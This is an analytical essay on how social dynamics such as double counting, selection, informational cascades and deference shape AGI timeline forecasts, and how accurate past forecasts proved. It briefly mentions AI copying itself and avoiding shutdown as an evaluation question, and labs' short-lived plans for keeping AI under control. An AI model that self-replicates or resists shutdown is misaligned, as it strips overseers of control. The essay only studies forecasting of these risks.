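Suppose someone gives even odds to a rapid takeoff, and then a friend describes a new test result that is three times as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. Three more friends then mention the same result, which all four saw in the same chart. The repeated reports add no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 75%. If the person multiplied the odds by three for each report, they would reach 81 to 1, or nearly 99%.

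People often make this mistake, even though it is obvious in a short example. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, use "illusion of consensus" to refer to this repetition of a single source rather than to a shared word. They had 240 people read made-up news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, another read four that cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Every group also read one pessimistic article. People who read articles citing four experts were 15 points more confident (on a 100-point scale) that the economy would improve than people who read a single optimistic article. Those who read four articles citing the same expert were 13 points more confident. The participants could mostly remember which experts they had read about, so forgetfulness doesn't explain the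 result.

Readers might reasonably have assumed that four journalists would quote the same expert only if she was good. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with essays by students, who lacked the expertise to check their sources, and the two groups were only one point apart. RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, however, describes a follow-up in which people gave more weight to a real consensus once they understood that the pollsters behind it had gathered their evidence independently.

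*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested the same mistake with money at stake. Participants had to estimate a number from four computer signals of equal quality. In one round, the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw those four signals. Others saw the 12 and then its average with each of the other signals, making 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. This second group had enough information to work out the original signals, but anyone who simply averaged the four messages would get 9.88, because the 12 was part of every message. Most people either solved the problem completely or came close to the simple average. When Enke and Zimmermann reduced the problem to two messages, the mistake almost disappeared.

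The true number in that round was 10, so the people who made the mistake happened to be closer. Double counting makes people too sensitive to their common source, which may be too high or too low. A community that passes around one impressive benchmark result will become too confident of a takeoff, and it will give up on the idea too readily if it passes around news of one disappointing model release.

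### Who joins

Suppose that 20% of the people in a field expect AGI soon, and that they are five times as likely as their colleagues to join a frontier laboratory. Believers and sceptics then join in a ratio of 100 (20 × 5) to 80, so believers make up 56% of the staff, although nobody has changed their mind. If half the sceptics then leave and all the believers stay, the believers' share rises to 71%.

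An outsider could correct for this selection if they knew how many times as likely believers are as others in the field to join the staff. If the ratio is five, a staff that is 56% believers has odds of 1.25 to 1, and dividing by five gives 0.25 to 1, which means 20% of the field are believers. But if the ratio could be anything from three to ten, believers could make up anywhere from 11% to 29% of the field.

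Some believers may have joined because they understood early how well larger models would work, so selection by itself doesn't show that they are wrong. Selection also can't explain why people change their minds after they join. If staff who had worked at a laboratory for five years all brought their forecasts forward in the same month, something else must have caused the change, such as a strong new result or a lot of talk about a weak one.

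### How sensible people can all follow a mistake

Even people who reason perfectly can end up agreeing on the wrong answer if they watch one another. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing, one at a time, between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better restaurant, and each has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person sees this and infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip and her own tip for B cancel out, so she goes by the 51% and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All hundred people end up in A, although their tips together make it practically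 certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often people who copy earlier choices end up making the wrong one. In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Someone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. If the first two people make the same choice, they start an informational cascade, in which the third person and everyone after her should copy that choice even if their own signals disagree.

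With p = 0.75, the first two people start a correct cascade 66% of the time and a wrong one 16% of the time. In the remaining 19% of cases they choose differently, and the third person is in the same position as the first. Over a long queue, the chance of a correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

A cascade settles on the right answer 81% of the time. A person who ignored everyone else and followed her own signal would be right 75% of the time, so the agreement of a thousand people in a cascade is hardly better evidence than one person's private opinion. If they had pooled their thousand signals, they would almost certainly have been right.

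Cascades break easily because they rest on information from only a few early people. A small piece of public news can break one, even if it is less reliable than one person's private signal. A better-informed person who arrives late and trusts her own evidence can also break one, as can a suspicion that circumstances have changed. In the model with p = 0.75, making an average of one extra signal public for every thousand people raises the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and making an average of ten public raises it to 98%.

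Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with agreement that gets stronger as more people join, because people punish dissent or like to conform. This difference suggests a way to test the San Francisco Consensus. If many people changed their forecasts at once after a modest disappointment, that would suggest a cascade. If their forecasts survived many disappointments, they would have to be relying on stronger evidence or feeling some pressure to agree.

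AI forecasters also tell one another much more than Banerjee's diners do. They publish dates, probabilities and long arguments, and a stated probability of 35% reveals more about someone's evidence than a yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by In Ho Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. But joining a laboratory and investing in one are yes-or-no choices, and someone who sees a hundred talented people take jobs at Anthropic doesn't learn which of them had good reasons.

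### When it makes sense to follow insiders

People who carefully examine the same good evidence tend to agree. Broomell and Budescu collect earlier studies that found correlations between experts' opinions of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures don't belong in the formula for ρ, which needs the correlation between experts' errors rather than their opinions. Two doctors who always make the right diagnosis, for example, agree perfectly without making any errors.

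The formula shows only how much a group improves on one of its members, so a group whose errors are closely correlated can still be very accurate if each member is. Suppose insiders are typically wrong by three years and all make the same errors, so that any number of them count as one. Outsiders are typically wrong by twelve years, but their errors are independent. It would take the average of sixteen outsiders' forecasts to match the accuracy of one insider's.

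The best reason to defer to insiders is that they may have private information. Suppose an outsider's own evidence favours slow progress by odds of 1.5 to 1, and an insider has seen internal results that favour fast progress by 3 to 1. If the two are independent, they favour fast progress by 2 to 1 together, and the outsider should now think fast progress is more likely. A second insider who has seen the same results provides no further evidence.

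An insider's prediction of fast progress is evidence of good results only if she would have been less likely to make it had the results been poor. If she would predict fast progress 90% of the time after good results and 45% of the time after poor ones, her prediction doubles the odds that the results were good, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. If selection, incentives or the mood of the office would lead her to make the same prediction 80% of the time even after poor results, the probability rises only to 53%. Published results are better evidence than her enthusiasm because other people can check them.

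Deference also deprives others of information. In a variation on their model, Bikhchandani and colleagues make the first person slightly better informed than the rest. The second person then always copies the first, and everyone after them learns only from the first person's signal. From the third person on, people would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed, because the second would then use her own judgement. An admired researcher who announces a date early can have the same effect without being wrong or dishonest. Banerjee points out that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

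### What philosophers disagree about

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of what to do when someone equally capable reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. He argues that if they are usually equally reliable, both should become much less confident. Thomas Kelly replies that the original evidence still counts, so the friend who did the sum correctly has more reason to stay confident than the one who didn't.

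Christensen also argues that people should judge an opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise they can too easily dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. For example, an engineer who expects AGI in 2028 could take an economist's forecast of 2060 as proof that the economist doesn't understand AI, and the economist could likewise conclude that the engineer has lost touch with reality. Neither would learn anything from the disagreement.

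Alvin Goldman argues that if a follower would believe whatever a guru said, the follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's testimony. Jennifer Lackey objects that followers often do some checking of their own. A researcher who adopts a colleague's forecast, but would have rejected it if the argument had been bad, provides some extra evidence. That seems right to me, and it means that people can defer to others to different degrees.

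The engineer and the economist are experts on different parts of the question. The engineer probably knows more about what next year's models will do, and the economist about how quickly hospitals will use them. It makes sense to defer to each on their own subject. Neither has much of an advantage on what happens after AI automates its own research.

### Reporting two numbers

Some forecasters try to limit these effects by reporting two probabilities. The first is their own impression, based on the evidence and arguments they have assessed themselves. The second is what they believe after taking other people's views into account. This practice is especially common in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where many people who worry about AI know one another.

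Suppose a researcher's own impression is that there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. Her colleagues say 60%, and she trusts them as much as herself, so she settles on 40%. If she reports only the 40%, her colleagues may take it as partial support for their view, even though half of it came from them. If she also reports the 20%, they learn that someone who examined the arguments found them less convincing. She should still use the 40% for decisions about her career or savings, because it takes account of everything she knows.

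Her impression is never completely separate from her colleagues' views, because they influenced which papers she read and which objections she thought worth examining. If everyone at the laboratory learned about AI from the same few essays, a survey of their private impressions would still count those essays many times. Asking people who had never read the essays would help more, as would having some forecasters write down their numbers and reasons before they see anyone else's.

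## Does belonging to the community change what people forecast?

Belonging to the community probably makes people expect AGI sooner, but nobody knows by how much. Measuring the effect would require recording what people expected before they joined a frontier laboratory or its social circle, then asking them again some years later. No such study seems to exist. The existing evidence consists of small surveys, eyewitness accounts and many accusations. The table grades the evidence for each effect as measured (someone collected numbers), observed (someone saw it happen) or alleged (someone argued that it must happen).

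| Suggested effect | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People borrow one another's dates | Measured | One small survey of volunteers |
| Believers are likelier to join | Difference measured, cause alleged | Few people, old data |
| Early dates get more publicity | Roughly measured | Compares different people |
| The social setting discourages late dates | Observed | Visitors' impressions |
| Money and reputation shift dates | Alleged | The incentives conflict |
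| Members resist outside arguments | Measured | About catastrophe, not dates, and sceptics resisted too |
| Moods move everyone at once | Swings measured, cause disputed | New evidence arrived at the same time |

### Whose dates people borrow

*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, the main websites of the effective altruism and rationalist communities. Respondents said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Respondents themselves, meaning their own reading of the arguments, and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had forecast AI's arrival from estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain.

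Four more people formed a middle group: Daniel Kokotajlo, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each got roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below the group. Giving more weight to first choices changed the order a little, but the same people stayed on top.

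Five people is not many, and the organisers put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in a single cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. A forum user who deferred to all three was mostly relying on one line of reasoning. One reader of the results admitted that even views that felt independent were heavily influenced by Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years. But deference didn't push everyone towards early dates, since anyone who copied Cotra in 2022 ended up with a later date than the San Francisco Consensus allows.

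Anyone could answer the survey, and Kokotajlo had suggested running it, so the sample may not represent even the forums' users. The survey may also have understated deference. Commenters pointed out that these communities admire people who have worked out their own view, which would tempt respondents to claim one. One commenter also suspected that some of the less-mentioned people took their dates from those mentioned most.

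Borrowed views are hard to separate from independent ones. A related post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, offers example statements for honest forecasters. In one, an imaginary forecaster spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and gets 2030, without having checked whether its assumptions hold. Survey respondents had to decide for themselves whether that counts as deference. The survey also didn't measure how far anyone's date moved, and it covered forum users rather than laboratory staff.

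### Who enters the field

Before the deep-learning boom, AGI research was a small and unfashionable part of AI, so it is natural to compare AGI researchers with other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses public predictions that MIRI had collected, converting each into the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. The table's counts and median dates are for predictions made since 2000. The last two columns come from a separate analysis by Stuart Armstrong, which included more predictions.

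| Group | Predictions | Median date | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) reports that about 85% of the 13 AGI researchers, or 11 people, gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 3% to 6% of the time. The 18-year gap between the groups' medians is therefore probably real, though its size could easily be wrong by a decade.

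Grace suggests that AGI researchers might be overoptimistic about their own projects, as most people are, or might know more, or might have chosen the subfield because they already expected success. She tried to distinguish these explanations by the shape of the data. Overoptimism might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction. Selection would make the AGI researchers' forecasts look like the earliest forecasts from the other group. Expertise might narrow the range of dates or rule some dates out. All three explanations fitted the data about equally well, as one would expect with only 13 people.

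AI Impacts treats the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, about two decades, as a likely upper limit on the selection effect. That limit may not apply to today's laboratories. Hardly anyone joined AGI research in 2005, when it was obscure, without believing in it, whereas a frontier laboratory in 2026 pays well enough to attract engineers who have no particular view about superintelligence. Selection among ordinary staff could therefore be weaker now. Among founders and early employees, who joined before the laboratories paid so well, it was probably as strong as it was among AGI researchers in 2005.

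An influential earlier finding that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions about AI came from a spreadsheet mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported the finding after examining 95 predictions. The column that was supposed to mark experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced the new breakdown in the table.

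Their other main finding, that people favour dates a couple of decades away, held up better. Every group except "others" still chose 10 to 25 years ahead more often than other ranges. A date 20 years away is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for the audience to check. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that older predictions were distributed much like newer ones, apart from the very oldest, which is weak evidence that new facts had little effect on people's forecasts.

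### Which dates get repeated

Early forecasts would circulate more widely than late ones even if nobody changed their mind. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People mostly announce opinions they think others don't share, and someone who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Collections of forecasts can also include the early view and omit the later one. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and MIRI's collection listed the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor, who bet against it.

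Surveys are less skewed towards exciting dates than public statements are, because people who have agreed to answer give a date whether or not it is exciting. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and estimated that the skew was less than a decade. Some of that difference may instead exist because the people who make public statements aren't the people who answer surveys.

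A recent case is clearer because it compares a published date with the date the same people expected. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI programmer arrives about a year and a half earlier than its authors expected when they published it, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* They had written a scenario rather than a forecast, and they said what they expected. But the scenario had the year in its title, and it spread much more widely than their reservations did.

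### Inside the scene

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people who worry about AI's long-term dangers as one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading papers that forum members have posted. Such a student would hear the community's forecasts long before having any professional reason to judge them. Forecasts could plausibly spread this way, but Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's practices and did not measure whether anyone's forecast changed.

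This community overlaps with the laboratories but is not identical to them. *Between Hype and History*, a review in American Affairs of Dwarkesh Patel's book of interviews with AI's leading figures, describes how many of the laboratories' researchers and executives took the same degrees, worked at the same companies or met at the same parties. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. News travels by private chat, shared document and informal blog. The review also describes strong norms against deferring to consensus and in favour of following an argument to strange conclusions. Those norms ought to protect people from copying one another, but a group can pride itself on independent thought and still agree about nearly everything.

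Patel's interviewees gave dates for AGI between 2025 and 2040, and the reviewer argues that mere hype would have produced more uniform answers. That is a fair point, but the book includes neither Yann LeCun nor Gary Marcus, and the reviewer concedes that it is "a community talking to itself". Newcomers who hear people argue over whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2040 can come away thinking that 2060 is not a serious answer.

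University researchers might have supplied more of those later dates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that when safety researchers built their own intellectual world, they escaped academia's faults but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

At the Berkeley conference in October 2026, most people Pariser talked to thought that AI would begin taking over its own development in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. A friend at a major laboratory told him that its plan for keeping AI under control covered the next 14 months, that a rival's plan was much the same, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for the period after that. On the panel that took superhuman AI by 2027 as its premise, a speaker who doubted the date could have said so and derailed the session, or accepted the date for an hour and discussed how to respond. Most people would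 accept it out of politeness.

Pariser sensed dread close to panic beneath the friendliness, though he stresses that he saw only a small part of the event. Frightened people may find it hard to consider that the threat is further off, but they may equally be frightened because they have looked at the evidence.

### The echo-chamber charge

A writer on the EA Forum put the complaint bluntly in an April 2025 post predicting that there would be no AGI by 2030. The writer considered the people who promoted early dates insular and intolerant of disagreement, and described them as "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other".

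One reply came from a researcher who also doubted that today's kind of model would lead to AGI, and who had recently explained those doubts to a couple of dozen safety researchers at a conference. Practically all of them wanted to hear the reasons, and the researcher grew annoyed at having to repeat them. Most understood the argument at once and had serious objections, and a very few agreed. But several newcomers seemed never to have come across the idea that current models might not be enough.

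The post's author cited the newcomers as proof, while another commenter replied that most of the report contradicted the charge. They were arguing about different parts of the charge. The conference is decent evidence against intolerance, since people who punish dissent don't usually seek it out. It is also some evidence of insularity, because the newcomers had never encountered a doubt that is common among academic AI researchers. The author also complained that forum users ridiculed LeCun instead of answering him, and someone replied that LeCun had never made a substantial argument. That exchange supports the author a little, whatever one thinks of LeCun.

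The same researcher noticed that people usually gave a 10% or 20% probability that AGI would need a completely different kind of AI, but spent most of their time thinking and talking as if that possibility didn't exist. Members of a community like this could give quite cautious answers in a survey and still sound certain in conversation.

### Money and reputation

A laboratory that expects AGI soon has a better pitch to investors and recruits than one that expects it in 2060, and employees with equity gain if investors believe it. American Affairs assumes that the industry's incentives favour overstatement. These incentives are a reason for suspicion, but nobody seems to have shown that staff with more equity forecast earlier dates for AGI, or that anyone's forecast changed when their shares vested.

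Concern for reputation can push forecasts later or earlier. Someone who publicly predicts superintelligence in 2027 will look foolish in 2028 if it hasn't come, and for most of AI's history an academic who talked about human-level machines risked ridicule. A professor may therefore give a later date than they believe. In Berkeley, where five to ten years counts as long, people may be embarrassed to say thirty and so give an earlier date.

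Departures from AI laboratories partly test whether pay is the main reason for early forecasts. If it were, people's forecasts should move later after they leave. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose his equity rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. His forecasts are still among the earliest, and he had published early ones before he joined. That fits selection much better than pay. Leopold Aschenbrenner also kept his views after leaving OpenAI, but he then started an investment fund that bets on AI, so he still has a financial interest in it. These two cases may not be representative, because people who quietly changed their minds after leaving would be much less well known.

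Wiblin reports that a senior employee of an AI company lengthened his timeline during 2025, while still working there, because reasoning models hadn't improved at messy tasks as he had hoped. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it suggests that people who work for AI companies can still change their forecasts against their apparent interest.

Some people plan for early dates for reasons that have little to do with how likely they think those dates are. In a comment on the forum post *Broad timelines*, someone who gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years argues that work aimed at early scenarios achieves more, partly because those scenarios are more dangerous and partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. This reasoning is sensible, but if everyone who accepts it spends their time planning for 2028, outsiders will conclude that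 they all expect AGI in 2028, and the planners may eventually come to expect it too. The same commenter says that deferring to other experts would not move the forecast much later.

Bets would cost people money if they exaggerated. One participant in the EA Forum thread offered to bet up to $10,000 against early dates. But someone who expects money to matter much less after superintelligence has little reason to accept a bet that pays out then.

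### Eight weeks of argument

If belonging to a group shapes what people believe, arguments from outside it should have less effect than their quality deserves. The closest thing to an experiment on this is a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, though it concerned the risk of catastrophe rather than the date of AGI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read, wrote and talked over eight weeks, and the worried participants spent a median of 31 hours on this while the sceptics spent 80.

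| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end. Argument explains only part of even that small change, because three of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates gave as their reason the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4.

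Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

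The institute recruited these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence about the effect of community. It is more interesting that they barely changed their forecasts, but this was true of both groups. Even the superforecasters, who are known for their willingness to change their minds, moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

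Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

For both groups, one of the more informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important news than follow their peers to fit in. The two look the same from the outside, and if everyone in a community waits for trusted peers to change their minds first, the news may take a long time to spread.

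### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward during 2026, so the dates can be checked against what AI was doing at the time. The forecasting website Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The first two dates in the table come from Wiblin, and the third comes from Metaculus's list of questions for late July 2026.

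| Time of forecast | Expected date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 years |

Progress itself was much steadier than the forecasts. The top score on Epoch's index rose from 142 to 154 between December 2024 and November 2025, close to its average pace since 2024, and it kept rising in the autumn while forecasters were moving their dates later. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend when it came out in August 2025, but that the public considered it a massive flop, apparently because people had compared it with their hopes.

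But the index measures only past progress, and a forecast depends on how fast AI will improve. If AGI lies a fixed distance ahead and progress is steady, the wait is the distance divided by the pace. Moving the date from July 2031 to November 2033 lengthens the wait, counted from the start of 2025, from 6.5 years to 8.8. Forecasters would make that change if they expected progress to be about a quarter slower than they had thought, which is a moderate change of opinion.

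They had some new reasons to expect that. According to Wiblin, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from running them for longer on each question, and there weren't enough chips to increase that time by the same factor again. Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining. Models trained in mathematics and code also still couldn't reliably book a flight.

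Other reasons were old, since people had known for years that models don't learn on the job and that there is more to AI research than writing code. Wiblin says these worries became "more salient" in late 2025, which describes a mood. He also admits he isn't confident in his technical explanation. He belongs to the community he is describing, since 80,000 Hours gives careers advice to people who want to work on AI risk, and he says he was among those who got carried away by reasoning models.

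The AI Futures Project changed its dates for a different reason: it was correcting a mistake in its model, not responding to new events in AI. The original model for *AI 2027* had left out how much harder improvements become to find as AI gets better, a factor that economists treat as standard. Including it, months after the scenario had spread around the world, delayed the forecast by one to two years. That change was small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In January 2026 Kokotajlo put the middle 80% of his probability for superintelligence between 2027 and 2195. By November he was leaning towards 2027 for fully automated AI research, so the delay hadn't lasted.

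The mood had turned by then because of Claude Opus 4.5. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop, and two months later he compared the new ones to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin says that, as far as he could tell, there had been no progress on any of the obstacles that people had blamed in the autumn, such as learning on the job. More computing power and more reinforcement learning had made models reliable enough that handing over a well-defined programming task became quicker than doing it. For a programmer that is a dramatic change, and it can happen while the underlying ability rises at its usual speed. The change was good evidence that agents had become more useful but weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive, because anyone extending the index in a straight line would have expected a model about that good at about that time.

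New evidence therefore explains part of each swing, and people seem to have overreacted in both directions. Wiblin thinks moods about AI have jumped around since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". A community that passes the same few results around would behave like this, but so would almost anyone who follows AI. AI Impacts surveys thousands of published researchers, and between 2022 and 2023 their forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Most of these researchers had nothing to do with San Francisco, yet their forecast moved more than five times as far as the one on Metaculus did in 2025.

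The communities' forecasts have differed for much longer than any of these shifts in mood lasted. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of existing before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2047. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding and includes a limit on cost, which explains some of the gap with Metaculus's forecast of 2032. Still, the 15-year gap is about six times the size of Metaculus's swing in 2025.

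## Whose forecasts have been right so far?

People who expect AGI soon predicted AI's 2025 test scores about right on average, while outsiders have mostly guessed too low. The best-known laboratory forecast of when AI would do real work was too early. The only forecasts of AGI's arrival that can be checked so far are the few that gave 2025, and they were wrong.

The table lists forecasts that have a date, a known author and a checked result. Insiders are people who run frontier laboratories. The community is people outside the laboratories who move in the same circles as the insiders and often share their expectations. Outsiders are superforecasters and expert panels, though some of those experts work in the AI industry.

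| Group | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI reaching olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Outsiders | Specialists, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Outsiders | Expert panel, late 2025 | 14% on hard programming problems in 2026 | 33% soon afterwards | Too slow |
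| Outsiders | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too slow |
| Community | Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | Effective computing power grows 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold | Too slow |
| Community | 421 survey respondents, start of 2025 | Scores on five AI tests | Two nearly exact, two higher, one lower | About right |
| Community | The same respondents | $16 billion in yearly revenue for three AI companies | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
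| Community | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Insiders | Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | About 50% at Anthropic after seven | Too fast |
| Insiders | Elon Musk, 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | Too fast |

### Low guesses from outside

The 2022 forecasts come from a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists considered threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the results concern AI's performance: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and scores on three older tests of competition mathematics, exam questions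 in many subjects, and reading comprehension. On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

The specialists may have done better only because they expected technology in general to advance quickly. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts don't always do better on AI, either. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran two earlier contests on AI tests. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters guessed too low both times, and experts guessed even lower.

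The institute's newer panel made a similar mistake. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time, so luck could have made the panel's error look larger than it was.

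In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Going from 1.5 hours to the experts' median of 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. That was METR's long-run average, but horizons had been doubling faster since 2024.

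### Biological anchors

The community has also made forecasts that were too slow. Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, published in 2020, centred on the 2050s for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She didn't work at a laboratory, though according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* she had help from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that when the leaders of Open Philanthropy, her employer, disagreed with her date, they generally favoured a later one.

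Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and then when developers would have that much. Better software makes each chip go further, so she counted effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If this has to grow by a factor D, and grows g-fold each year, the wait in years is

T = log D / log g

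Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the total growth needed at twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. The full model is more complicated, so these figures aren't its own forecasts.

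Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that software would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Correcting that alone cuts the 22 years to 13. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She lowered that rate because researchers could optimise directly for an image test but not for transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gap between her figure and the actual one came from the study and one-third from her adjustment.

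This matters because one of Alexander's readers suspected that Cotra had settled on a respectable date in advance under social pressure. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that Cotra had used the only study of its kind, and that her forecast would have been far too late even if she had rounded the study's figure up. The reader answered that Cotra later shortened her forecast by changing other parts of the model, so she could have chosen an earlier date from the start. The arithmetic doesn't show what influenced her, but it does suggest that pressure explains at most about a third of the error in the software figure.

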